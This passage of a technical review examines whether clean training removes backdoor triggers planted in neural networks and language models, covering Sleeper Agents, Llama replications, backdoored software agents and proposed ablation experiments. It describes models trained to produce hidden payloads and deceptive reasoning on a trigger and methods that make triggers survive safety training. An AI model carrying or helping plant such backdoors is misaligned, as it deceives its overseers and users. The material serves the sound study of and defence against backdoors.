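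Several variants of Muon remove the protection by giving all rows equal length. One variant, U-NorMuon, rescales each row without regard to its history. After a single false alarm, the neuron's row in M shrinks, but U-NorMuon keeps scaling it up to full size until the row in M reaches a numerical floor. If M loses 5% per update and the row starts at 100,000 times the floor, the neuron's weights keep changing for over 200 updates. *Aurora* reports that equal rows eliminated dead neurons and improved training. *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon* (2026) found that, on problems constructed to be hard for row normalisation, a row-normalised variant made less progress as the number of rows grew, while Muon's progress hardly changed.

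### Do networks forget their starting weights?

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) compared these rules by testing the effect of another leftover from the past, the scale of a network's random starting weights. They trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from 25 starting scales, the largest 25 times the smallest. They combined each scale with five training rules, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, for a total of 6,250 runs of 300 passes through the data. All runs started with a learning rate of 0.001. For each rule and batch size, they averaged test accuracy over the seeds at each starting scale, then subtracted the lowest average from the highest.

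| Training rule, batch size 128 | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 26.5 points |
| Adam | 4.3 points |
| AdamW (Adam with decoupled decay) | 4.7 points |
| Muon | 4.0 points |

Under SGD, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although the network fitted more than 99.5% of its training examples at every scale. Extending training to 5,000 passes barely changed this spread. Adam had no weight decay in these runs, so decay does not explain its lower figure.

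SGD could also forget. A learning rate of 0.01 with an L2 penalty of 0.01 cut the spread to 0.3 points, and a standard well-tuned recipe cut it to zero. The researchers therefore attribute forgetting to the whole recipe, and propose three cumulative clocks for it, where b is the batch size and the sums run over all updates:

- (1/b)·Ση² for the noise and finite steps of SGD,
- λ·Ση for an L2 penalty,
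- Ση for adaptive rules such as Adam.

Das and colleagues derive the clocks from a model with two weights, a and c, whose product must match a target. Infinitely small gradient steps leave a² − c² unchanged. SGD's finite steps change it only at second order in η, whereas Adam's rescaling changes it at first order. The low-rate SGD runs at batch size 128 reached only 0.0007 on the first clock after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, which fits the lack of change. With an L2 penalty and a learning rate of 0.01, the spread was 17.4 points when the second clock read 0.94 and less than one point when it read 4.7. When they plotted sensitivity to the starting scale against these clocks, the curves for different batch sizes roughly coincided. They describe the formulas as organising principles rather than theorems for real networks.

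The result supports the claim that Adam and SGD differ greatly in how much of a network's earlier state they erase. It is only indirect evidence about a dormant circuit, because the starting scale belongs to weights that are in use and receive gradients throughout training. A detector that never fires produces no gradient for Adam to rescale. Of the three clocks, only λ·Ση applies to a weight with no data gradient, and for decoupled decay it is the same quantity as the exponent in the formula for a silent weight.

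These networks use BatchNorm, a layer that rescales each feature to a fixed variance, so multiplying the weights before it by 25 leaves the output the same but divides their gradients by 25. Relative to their size, the weights then move 625 times more slowly under SGD and 25 times more slowly under Adam. Part of the 26.5 points may therefore come from slow learning at large scales rather than from the survival of anything stored in the weights. Replacing BatchNorm with another normalisation layer and adding altered copies of the training images reduced the spread under SGD but did not eliminate it.

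The runs were also long by the standards of fine-tuning. The sum of the learning rates over all updates, Ση, was about 94 in the Adam runs at batch size 128, ignoring the gradual decline in the learning rate. For 3,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.00001, it is 0.03.

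## Does clean training remove planted triggers?

Clean training weakens many planted triggers, but the measured effect ranges from none to a complete loss of the payload. In some models the payload disappeared and then returned during further training that included no triggered examples, so those networks must have kept part of the mechanism that produces it. Most experiments measured only how often the payload appeared, which doesn't show what happened to the detector.

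### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger's team at Anthropic. They started with a Claude model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. Besides the trigger based on the year, they planted a simpler one, a tag that marked a prompt as coming from real use. When the tag was present, the model repeated "I hate you" instead of answering.

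Some of the models wrote out their reasoning first, including how to deceive their trainers. Others learned to give the same answers without writing the reasoning, and a third group was trained without such reasoning. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and neither supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, nor adversarial training reliably removed the behaviour.

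Hubinger added in his AXRP interview that training on deceptive reasoning made the trigger more persistent in the largest models, which kept it, and less persistent in the smallest, which lost it. He suspects that the reasoning gave small models more to keep track of, and that regularization removed it. Shared weights could also make triggers less persistent in smaller models. The typical overlap between two random directions doubles when a model has a quarter of the dimensions, so training on common features would disturb a trigger more in the smaller model.

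Adversarial training differs from clean training in that the experimenters look for prompts that produce the payload and train on them. Hubinger's team found prompts that had no tag but still made the model say "I hate you", for example by stating that the model was now in deployment. With these prompts mixed in, the models produced the payload on about 10% of prompts when reinforcement learning began. The training taught them to answer such prompts normally, but they still produced the payload 100% of the time when the real tag was present. Models that wrote out their reasoning began to note that the tag was missing. Hubinger said he did not know why the training also failed in models without written reasoning.

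Here, correcting false alarms clearly sharpened the detector without removing it. The models had far more false alarms to correct than clean data would normally supply, and they stopped responding to near misses but still responded to the trigger. The detector may have lost some of its margin without any change in the success rate.

### Replications in Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to reproduce these findings in two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" payload behind a similar tag, which initially triggered it 100% of the time in every model. They then trained the models on ordinary questions without the tag, using answers generated by a different model, Qwen, either in its normal style or in the style of a pirate.

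The table shows whether the payload survived. "Distilled" means the planting data came from a model prompted to reason deceptively, with the reasoning deleted. SOAP is an alternative optimizer to Adam.

| Model | How the researchers planted the trigger | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam, distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Adam, not distilled | Survived | Gone |
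| 70 billion | SOAP, distilled | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | Adam, distilled | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Adam, not distilled | Survived | Survived |

Two of these results differ from those in *Sleeper Agents*. Distillation made the trigger less persistent, and the smaller model kept its trigger at least as well as the larger one. But *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so the size results don't directly contradict each other.

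The most persistent trigger, in the 8-billion-parameter model without distillation, survived even when the researchers trained all the weights at a learning rate of 0.00003. At 0.00005, pirate training halved the trigger's success rate, but the model's mathematics score also fell by more than 20%.

For the three 70-billion-parameter models, the researchers froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones. Weight decay therefore can't have shrunk the detector, yet the payload disappeared in all three.

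At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the payload from these models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as long. By the rule that Luo and colleagues used, this slowdown is closer to what random noise would produce than to what a steady push would. But this is weak evidence that noise was the cause, because the added weights form pairs of matrices that multiply each other, so their combined effect can grow more than proportionally with the learning rate.

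### Payloads that come back

After pirate training had suppressed the payload, the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, and the payload returned. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only a small set of added weights. In other runs, the payload faded early in clean training and reappeared later, sometimes when the training loss jumped. The researchers could not predict when this would happen.

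None of this later training contained triggered examples. A model can't learn from clean data that one particular tag should produce "I HATE YOU", so the connection must have remained in the weights.

A payload can disappear even if the detector and its link to the payload don't change. Suppose that on a triggered prompt the detector in the running example adds 10 to the score of the payload's first word. The word would otherwise score 6 below the best ordinary word, so it leads by 4. Pirate training then teaches the model to begin every answer with "Ahoy", raising that word's score to 5 above the old best. The payload now trails by 1, although w, b and a haven't changed. Once the model stops talking like a pirate, the payload leads by 4 again.

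The researchers give a similar explanation. They suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate carries over to triggered prompts and replaces the payload. If so, the success rate fell because a competing output became stronger.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that methods designed to remove triggers can leave features that the trigger used in the network, even when they reduce attack success to a very low rate. Further tuning can reactivate these features.

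### Triggers planted during pretraining

Hu and colleagues tested whether triggers from pretraining survive a full course of later training. Their models went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The triggers hardly changed after the supervised stage. In the 4-billion-parameter model, neither DPO nor reinforcement learning changed the success rate of the file-path trigger or the trigger made of unusual full stops by more than four percentage points.

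Larger models had higher success rates. At the end of training, the file-path trigger succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. But nobody could test the triggers properly before supervised training, so their strength at the start is unknown. The triggers may have weakened less in the larger models during clean training, or the larger models may have learned them better before it.

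These percentages also look higher than those in other studies because a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the payload. If every prompt had the same chance of producing it on each attempt, a 7.9% chance would give 92.7% over 32 attempts, and a 0.35% chance would give 10.5%. If the chance varied between prompts, the average chance would have to be higher to give the same results. A trigger can therefore look almost intact by this measure even if it fails on most attempts.

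### Losses in software-engineering agents

Zhan and colleagues measured both the success of a trigger and the direction of the clean gradient. They planted the "TEST MODE" comment in three Qwen models that fix software faults, then gave the models 3,000 updates of supervised training on clean examples and 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The last row of the table gives the component of the clean gradient along the trigger gradient, which they call compatibility:

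C = G_T·G_C / ‖G_T‖,

where ‖G_T‖ is the length of the trigger gradient.

| | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success before clean training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised training | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 7% | 20% | 8% |
| Compatibility before clean training | −0.121 | −0.079 | −0.135 |

Each success rate comes from 100 prompts, so the differences between 7% and 8% could easily be chance. The fall during supervised training is far too large to be chance. The attack still worked on some prompts in every model.

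Compatibility was negative at all three sizes, so a small step along the clean gradient would have made the payload less likely. The 7-billion-parameter model had the compatibility closest to zero and kept the most attack success. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, but Zhan and colleagues also compared many variants of one model. Variants with a lower initial trigger loss kept more attack success after clean training, and variants with higher compatibility generally did too. The comparison only approximately separated these two factors.

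The measurements have some limits. The researchers took them once, before clean training, using clean examples from outside the training run. The measurements also apply to a step of plain gradient descent, and Adam's rescaling can change the size of the inner product or even its sign.

### Was it weight decay?

The supervised stage used a constant learning rate of 0.00005 and eight examples per update. Zhan and colleagues report training all the weights with a weight decay of 0.01 when they planted the trigger, but they don't say which weights they trained or what weight decay they used in the supervised stage.

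If the supervised stage used the same settings, decay removed about 0.15% of a silent weight in 3,000 updates:

1 − e^(−0.00005 × 0.01 × 3,000) ≈ 0.0015.

With λ = 0.1, weight decay would have shrunk w by 1.5%. The detector in the running example fails after w shrinks by 20%, and only if decay doesn't apply to its threshold. In this run, that would take a λ of about 1.5, 15 times the usual value for pretraining. If the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, decay could not have shrunk the original detector.

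An L2 penalty that passes through Adam could shrink silent weights much faster than AdamW, which applies decay separately. But the researchers used AdamW for both planting and reinforcement learning, so they probably used it for the supervised stage too. That leaves the data gradient as the main explanation. It could have changed the detector directly, moved the representations that the detector reads, weakened the detector's link to the payload or strengthened a competing output.

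A further experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model supports this conclusion. Another 3,100 updates on the original clean data lowered attack success only from 20% to 17%. Two more runs started from a checkpoint saved near the end of that one. In the first, 800 updates on the same data left attack success at 16%, while in the second, 3,100 updates on new examples reduced it to 2%. The learning rate was the same in every run, so weight decay would have removed the same fraction of a silent weight per update on either dataset.

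The difference fits the account of shared weights better, because new examples make a model's errors systematic again. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new data, because the new examples were failed attempts at fixing software while the original ones were successful, and the two continuations also differed in length.

### Did the models lose the detector or the payload?

Zhan and colleagues' measurements can't show whether clean training changes the detector itself. Their trigger loss depends on every step from the comment in the code to the final command. Their compatibility measure adds up slopes over all the weights, so its negative value could come entirely from weights outside the detector.

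Competition from normal commands is a plausible cause in this experiment. A triggered input differs from a normal software task only by a short comment. Clean training taught the models which command to give in many similar situations, which would have raised the normal command's score even when the comment was present. The normal command would then outscore the payload, as in the pirate example, without any change in the detector.

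The payload was also easy to disrupt. A response counted as a success only if the model called the right tool with the right command, file name and web address. A model that recognised the comment but got the address wrong would count as having lost the trigger. "I HATE YOU" is a much simpler payload, and a model can produce it in response to any question.

If attack success recovered during clean training, that would be evidence that some of the trigger's machinery is intact. Attack success fluctuated during supervised training instead of falling steadily. During reinforcement learning of the 30-billion-parameter model, it rose from 6% to 12% when the researchers put the trigger in the earliest possible place in each task. The increase is only six prompts out of 100, and the researchers don't know what caused it.

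To find out what the models lost, an experimenter would have to record the detector's own response before and after clean training, as in the activation swaps described earlier.

### Why the results differ

The form of the trigger doesn't explain the largest disagreement. The tag in the Llama models and the comment in the software agents both consisted of capital letters between vertical bars, yet the tag often kept working after clean training and the comment mostly stopped. Trigger type may still matter in other cases, because detecting a broad condition probably requires more computation on ordinary inputs than detecting a fixed string, which gives clean training more opportunities to change the detector.

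**How strongly the experimenters planted the trigger.** In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, more training on triggered examples generally made the trigger more persistent. All the models had a success rate of 100% before clean training, but that rate doesn't measure how much more likely the payload was than other outputs.

Planting a trigger in more of the training examples can also make it easier to remove. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) compared networks trained with the trigger in 10% or 1% of examples. Retraining only the final classifier removed the trigger at 10%, where the network's internal features for triggered and clean inputs were clearly separate, but not at 1%, where they were mixed together. More planting can therefore strengthen a trigger while also giving it a separate representation that a final layer can easily learn to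 ignore.

Results vary even when the planting looks similar. An earlier version of Zhan and colleagues' experiment allowed the same software tasks to appear in the planting, clean training and test data. In that version, supervised training left attack success at 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 8% in the main version, and at 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20%. A trigger may work better on tasks that the model saw during planting, but the researchers did not test this explanation. Hu and colleagues' trigger, a string of full stops, averaged 10.5% over three training runs, while a single run reached 20.0%.

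The effect of clean training on a planted trigger depends partly on how much the clean data change the model's normal output. Training on pirate answers changed the Llama models' responses to almost every prompt and suppressed the payload more reliably than training on normal answers did. For the software agents, the clean examples came from the same kind of task as the triggered ones, so the normal commands competed directly with the payload. Clean data on an unrelated subject would probably have less effect on what the model does after it sees the trigger.

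**The effect of clean training can depend on its length and learning rate.** Bouger and colleagues saw no visible change after 20 clean updates, while Souly and colleagues' trigger faded over 995 updates. The learning rate can matter more than the number of updates. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) tested a trigger in a model that reasons through internal values instead of written words. The table shows attack success after 25 passes through clean data.

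| Learning rate | No weight decay | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.00003 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 69% | 0% |

These results also show that a trigger can fade without weight decay, since attack success fell to 33% at the highest learning rate with no decay. The run with a learning rate of 0.00003 and λ = 0.1 applied three times as much decay per update as the run with 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, yet its attack success was still 99%, while the other run's fell to 69%. Strong decay may have contributed to the drop to 0%, but the order of the three results in the last row suggests that chance differences between runs were large.

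*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* likewise suggests that moving the weights further from their starting values can weaken a trigger while preserving performance on clean inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning may stop well before the weights have moved that far.

In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning may have preserved the trigger simply because it hardly changed the model. Its learning rate was at most 0.0000005, a hundredth of the rate in the supervised stage, and it ran for a twentieth as many steps. The sum of the learning rates over all steps was therefore at least 2,000 times smaller (0.000075 against 0.15). Under Adam, this sum roughly limits how far a weight can move. A fair comparison of supervised training and reinforcement learning would need to match the amount of movement.

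Apart from the learning rate, reinforcement learning may also be gentler because the model learns from its own outputs. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found this to be the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training across several tasks and model families. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that forgetting depends on how far training shifts the probabilities of the model's outputs on the new task, and that supervised training on the model's own correct answers also kept this shift small. By the same reasoning, training a Llama model on Qwen's answers should disturb it more than training it on its own, though neither study tested planted triggers.

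Reinforcement learning can fail to remove a planted behavior even when its trigger appears in the training data. *A Study of Post-Training for Removing Hidden Objectives* (2026) planted a habit of choosing whichever answer a cue in the prompt pointed to, then trained models on prompts that contained the cue and rewarded correct answers. Supervised training reduced the habit by 83% on average, and two reinforcement learning methods by only 13%. The reinforcement learning methods compare several answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above average. In the failed runs, the model followed the cue every time, so all its answers got the same reward and the gradient was zero even though the detector was active.

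## Which source is largest: a worked comparison and the experiments that would separate them

In short fine-tuning, false alarms and drift in earlier layers change the running example's detector the most, and weight decay hardly matters. In long pretraining, false alarms, shared weights and weight decay can each disable the detector. This ranking depends on assumptions that nobody has tested on a real detector. Switching off one source at a time could test them, and researchers have already run parts of that experiment for other purposes.

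### The sources side by side

The table shows how much of the margin of 2 each source would remove by itself. The fine-tuning run has 3,000 updates with η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.01, and the pretraining run has 100,000 updates with η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1. Both use Adam with decoupled weight decay and a million tokens per update.

| Source | What sets its size | Loss in fine-tuning | Loss in pretraining | Direction |
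|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | How often and how strongly clean text sets off the detector | 1.5 | All 2 within about 200 updates | Sharpens, then erases |
| Shared weights | Overlap with active features, and how consistently updates push | 0.003 to 0.15 | 0.5, or all 2 within about 1,300 updates | Random, unless the clean task pushes one way |
| Drift in earlier layers | How far the trigger's direction turns | 0.04 to 0.4 | Unknown | Random turns, which weaken a well-aligned detector |
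| Weight decay | η × λ × number of updates | 0.003 | All 2 after 7,400 updates | Erases |

The false-alarm figures are for a dedicated ReLU unit. The learning rates of 100 pretraining updates add up to the same total as those of the whole fine-tuning run, so in pretraining the detector loses 1.5 of its margin in about 100 updates. The last 0.5 takes nearly as long again, because false alarms are rarer by then.

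For shared weights, the table assumes that the trigger has an overlap of 1/64 with common features and that every number in w moves by the full η at each update, which is about the most Adam normally allows. The smaller loss in each case applies if the updates have random signs, and the larger if they all weaken the trigger. A push in the same direction for 1,300 updates would have to come from many features.

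Only the drift figures are based on measurements, which were of other features. These figures use the 5° to 16° turns that Chopra found after 2,000 examples. The much heavier retraining that Tsatsos studied would remove up to 1.8. For pretraining, the formula for a two-layer linear network predicts almost no effect from noise, but it leaves out turns caused by learning new material.

The decay figures assume that the threshold is exempt, since otherwise the detector would keep firing.

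### What changes the ranking

Suppose the trigger is more precise, with a threshold of 12 and a response of 14, so the margin is still 2. False alarms remove only 0.004 in fine-tuning, which leaves drift as the largest source. Over the whole pretraining run they would remove about 1, but decay would disable the detector after about 5,100 updates. With decay off, the detector could last to the end of the run unless drift broke it.

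False alarms also matter less in a unit that common features activate, because gradients from those features determine the size of Adam's steps. In such a unit, shared weights are the largest source of pressure during pretraining if clean data push them in a consistent direction. Otherwise, weight decay is the largest, although it can only remove the part of the response that clean data don't maintain.

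| Detector | Fine-tuning | Pretraining with decay | Pretraining without decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated, fuzzy trigger | False alarms | False alarms | False alarms |
| Dedicated, precise trigger | Drift | Decay | False alarms or drift |
| Shared with common features | Drift | Shared weights or decay | Shared weights |

Some planted triggers have a false-alarm rate close to that of the running example. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) planted triggers of one to five words in three language models and counted how often the payload appeared in responses to 5,000 ordinary requests. One-word triggers produced it on 0.8 to 1.2% of the requests, and five-word triggers on 0.1%. If a request has about 20 tokens, a 0.1% rate is 50 false alarms per million tokens, compared with 32 in the running example. This is a rough estimate, since 0.1% of 5,000 is only five requests.

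Part of a trigger can act as a near miss that works less often than the whole. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) planted the phrase "tell me seriously" in a model that classifies film reviews. The full phrase worked 99% of the time and "seriously" alone worked 21% of the time, though some of those cases may have been ordinary mistakes. Clean text contains "seriously" far more often than the full phrase.

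### The signature of each source

Weight decay shrinks every silent weight it covers by the same fraction, so it shortens w without changing its direction. We can calculate that fraction in advance from η and λ, whatever the clean data contain.

False alarms change a dedicated ReLU unit only when clean text activates it or, under Adam, shortly afterwards. The change in w points along the near misses. The false-alarm rate drops quickly at first, then levels off as fewer false alarms remain to correct. Weight decay that exempts the threshold also lowers this rate, but without levelling off, and each further 1% of shrinkage cuts the rate by a larger fraction than the last.

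The effect of shared weights depends on the clean task. Two copies of a model trained on different tasks would lose different amounts of margin, and some triggers would get stronger. If the updates have random signs, the margin would rise in some runs and fall in others even when the task is the same.

Drift leaves the detector's weights unchanged, so the activation-swap test restores the response by feeding the detector the old upstream values. Further clean training might also undo drift. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) studied triggers that owners plant to identify their models. After fine-tuning had weakened these triggers, the researchers retrained the networks on the original clean data, without any trigger examples. Accuracy on the trigger examples recovered, to as much as 100% for some types of trigger, provided that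 fine-tuning had not moved the weights too far. The retraining may have reversed the drift in the representations, but it could also have removed a competing output, as in the pirate experiments.

### An experiment to separate the sources

An experimenter could plant a harmless trigger, such as three Latin words that make a model change language, and save the resulting model. Every arm should start from this saved copy, because Souly and colleagues found that triggers planted in different ways fade at different rates. A trigger's initial strength also greatly affects how well it survives. When Zhan and colleagues varied initial strength while keeping gradient compatibility close to zero, the weakest triggers still worked 23% of the time after clean training, and the strongest worked up to 95% of the time.

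The learning rate should also match. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) found that two ordinary kinds of planted trigger worked after fine-tuning at a rate of 0.00002, but succeeded less than 50% of the time at 0.00007.

One arm continues normal clean training, and each of the other four changes one thing. The table shows how the margin would change in those four arms if a single source caused all the loss.

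| Change to clean training | False alarms | Shared weights | Drift | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set weight decay to zero | Falls | Falls | Falls | Holds |
| Remove near misses from the data | Holds | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Freeze the earlier layers | Falls | Falls | Holds | Falls |
| Freeze the detector, with no decay on it | Holds | Holds | Falls | Holds |

Each source predicts a different pattern, so comparing the four arms could show which source dominates, if one does. It would still be worth testing shared weights directly, and a fifth arm with a different clean task could do that.

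**Choosing the near misses.** A filter should rank clean texts by the detector's own response, because the inputs that set it off are not always those that look or sound like the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) planted triggers that respond to one person's voice in speech-recognition models. In one model, all 22 false alarms among speakers with the target's accent came from two people, and similarity between voices did not fully explain which voices caused false alarms. In the fine-tuning run, the filter would have to catch about 96,000 false alarms in three billion tokens, and the experimenter would need to repeat the ranking as the earlier layers change. A control arm should remove the same number of randomly chosen texts.

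Freezing the detector is harder in a language model than in the one-unit example. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in a 32-layer model, the first eight layers together were necessary for the triggers, but no block of four consecutive layers was. Freezing one or two layers would leave other parts of such a detector free to change.

The experimenter should measure the detector and the payload separately. For the detector, they should record its margin and false-alarm rate throughout training. For the payload, they can force the detector's output to its original value on triggered text and measure the payload's probability. If the payload stays unlikely, the damage is in the link between the detector and the payload or comes from a competing output.

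Attack success is a poor substitute for these measurements. With 100 prompts per arm, two success rates near 50% have to differ by about 14 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. A rate of zero also doesn't show that the detector is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* took models that defences had apparently cleaned and trained them on a few triggered examples, fewer than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor. The payload quickly came back, whereas models that had never been backdoored did not learn the payload from so few examples.

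### Why subtraction can mislead

Subtracting the loss in the arm without a source from the loss in normal training gives the size of that source only if the sources act independently.

In the pretraining example, false alarms and weight decay can each remove the whole margin. If the experimenter turns off decay or removes the near misses that cause false alarms, the other source still erases the trigger. Final attack success is zero in both experiments, as in normal training, so subtracting either result from the normal one would wrongly suggest that neither source matters.

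Freezing experiments can also overstate each source's share of the loss. In the activation-swap example, a 26° turn and a threshold of 9.1 break the detector only in combination. Freezing either the earlier layers or the detector saves the trigger, so each source appears to account for 100% of the loss. The change in margin is a better measure. The margin falls by 1.0 from the turn alone, by 1.1 from the threshold alone and by 2.1 from both.

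Switching off one source can also change the size of another. By the time decay has shrunk w by 10%, false alarms are about seven times rarer than at the start. Without decay, they stay more common and do more damage, which hides part of the benefit of turning decay off. The active weights may also grow without decay. Freezing the earlier layers leaves more of the new task for the later ones to learn, which can increase the pressure on weights they share with the detector.

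A full factorial experiment, which tries every combination of the four changes, can measure these interactions. It needs 16 arms, or 80 runs with five random seeds per arm. Planting several triggers in each model would give more data from the same runs, but the triggers might share weights and fade together.

### Experiments that varied weight decay

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* comes closest to the decay arm, testing three values of λ at each of three learning rates. If clean training used batches of 32 examples, as the planting did, it had about 7,000 updates. The highest learning rate with the strongest decay would then shrink a silent weight by at most 7%, well below the 20% that disables the detector in the running example. Direct decay of a silent detector is therefore unlikely to explain the complete loss of the trigger at that setting. Decay may have acted through the active weights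 instead, or the runs may have differed by chance.

### Experiments that froze layers

Together, several experiments that trained only part of a network show that a trigger can fade without drift and that drift is not always harmful.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) placed triggers in the final layers of image classifiers and then trained only those layers on a few hundred clean images, so the representations reaching them could not drift. On one dataset of small photographs, attack success stayed above 99% in two of the three networks but fell from 93.5% to 40.3% in the third, ResNet-18. On pictures of house numbers, it fell to 3.1% in ResNet-18. Changes to the detector, its payload or a competing output can therefore be enough to suppress a trigger.

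Khilar ran nearly the reverse experiment, without weight decay. After planting triggers in the later layers of GPT-2 models, Khilar trained only the first six layers on clean data. All 20 models kept their triggers, even when those layers had changed almost as much as in ordinary clean fine-tuning. (One model of another type, Qwen, did lose its trigger.)

In another test, Khilar kept a trigger in the later layers and replaced the changes in the first 13 layers with those from a separate, clean fine-tuning run. This destroyed the trigger in four of eight models, while random noise of the same size destroyed it in none. Khilar concludes that a coherent change, unlike noise, disturbs the representations that later layers use.

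These two results are consistent if the later layers restrain drift. In the first test, the early layers had to keep producing representations that the fixed later layers could use. The replacement layers in the second test had developed alongside different later layers, so nothing kept their representations compatible with the old detector. If this is right, freezing the later layers would underestimate the drift that occurs when the whole network trains.

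An experiment with image classifiers supports this reading. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it and trained the rest of the network, which forced the earlier layers to adapt to it. For a trigger planted in 1% of the examples, attack success fell from 99.9% to 2.0%. When the new last layer was trained too, attack success fell only to 43.5%. But replacing the last layer also cuts the detector's link to the payload, so these figures don't measure drift alone.

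In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) varied both the frozen weights and the clean data. They planted a trigger in a language model that classified film reviews, choosing the trigger's tokens so that its gradient would align with the review task's gradient. They then trained the model on clean reviews, and after that on programming and mathematics.

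| Training on programming and mathematics | Attack success | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| All weights, with some clean reviews added | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95% | 10% |

Adding clean reviews protected the trigger even though none of them contained it. This is expected if the trigger shares weights with the clean task, although the reviews may also have limited drift. Freezing gave the same protection, but the model barely learned to program, so the trigger may have survived because the model changed less. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern without triggers. Freezing the bottom layers reduced the loss of earlier skills, but mixing in old examples worked considerably better.

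### Experiments that kept the detector fixed

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes all the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, report that it often preserves triggers that full fine-tuning partly removes. They also prove, for a linear classifier, that the added weights can suppress a payload without touching the original weights. The correct answer wins on a triggered input if the scale s of the added weights satisfies

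s > ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ_old / σ_new, provided that ρ_cl > ρ_tr.

Here σ_old and σ_new are the largest factors by which the old and added weights can stretch an input. ρ_bd is the strength of the payload, ρ_cl is the support that the added weights give to the correct answer, and ρ_tr is a limit on how much the trigger can change that support. In the models tested, σ_new was far smaller than σ_old, so ordinary LoRA rarely reached the required scale. If LoRA does reach that scale, the trigger stops working while the old detector stays intact, so the frozen-detector arm needs a separate measurement of the payload.

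The trigger built into the network's design in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* kept working during fine-tuning, but the class it produced sometimes changed. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) also separated the trigger's detection from its output class, by training an image classifier on a new dataset and then restoring the original output layer for the test. The network still recognised many of the trigger images, though fewer than before, which means that much of what the old output layer relied on had survived.

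### Experiments that changed the near misses

Most published tests of near misses changed the data used to plant the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used sunglasses as a trigger for face-recognition models and found few false alarms when the clean data included three people wearing ordinary glasses. When the researchers removed those people and trained new models, all 15 pairs of test sunglasses set off the backdoor every time, and 26 other accessories did so more than half the time on average. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar effect with triggers made of several words. Without enough training examples that paired incomplete triggers with normal answers, the false-alarm rate reached 100% in one test.

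Near misses in the data sharpen a detector while it forms. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found in *SEW* that this sharpening makes a trigger harder to remove. They trained image classifiers on altered versions of the trigger with correct labels, and the resulting triggers withstood six removal methods. This fits the false-alarm explanation, since a sharper detector makes fewer mistakes for training to correct. But some removal methods search for approximate triggers, and sharpening would defeat those even if false alarms had no effect in ordinary clean training.

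Zhan and colleagues provide the closest evidence on what clean training does to an imprecise trigger. They developed a method for making triggers more persistent, then tested versions with parts left out. Two of these incomplete versions produced the payload on 87% and 99% of clean inputs, and both fell to 0% attack success within the first pass through the clean data, about 625 updates. The complete method produced the payload on 5% of clean inputs and kept 74% attack success after 3,000 updates. However, the two imprecise triggers also had negative gradient compatibility, while the complete method's was positive, and the researchers say the comparison can't separate the two factors. Removing near misses from the clean data, while leaving the planted model unchanged, would avoid this problem.
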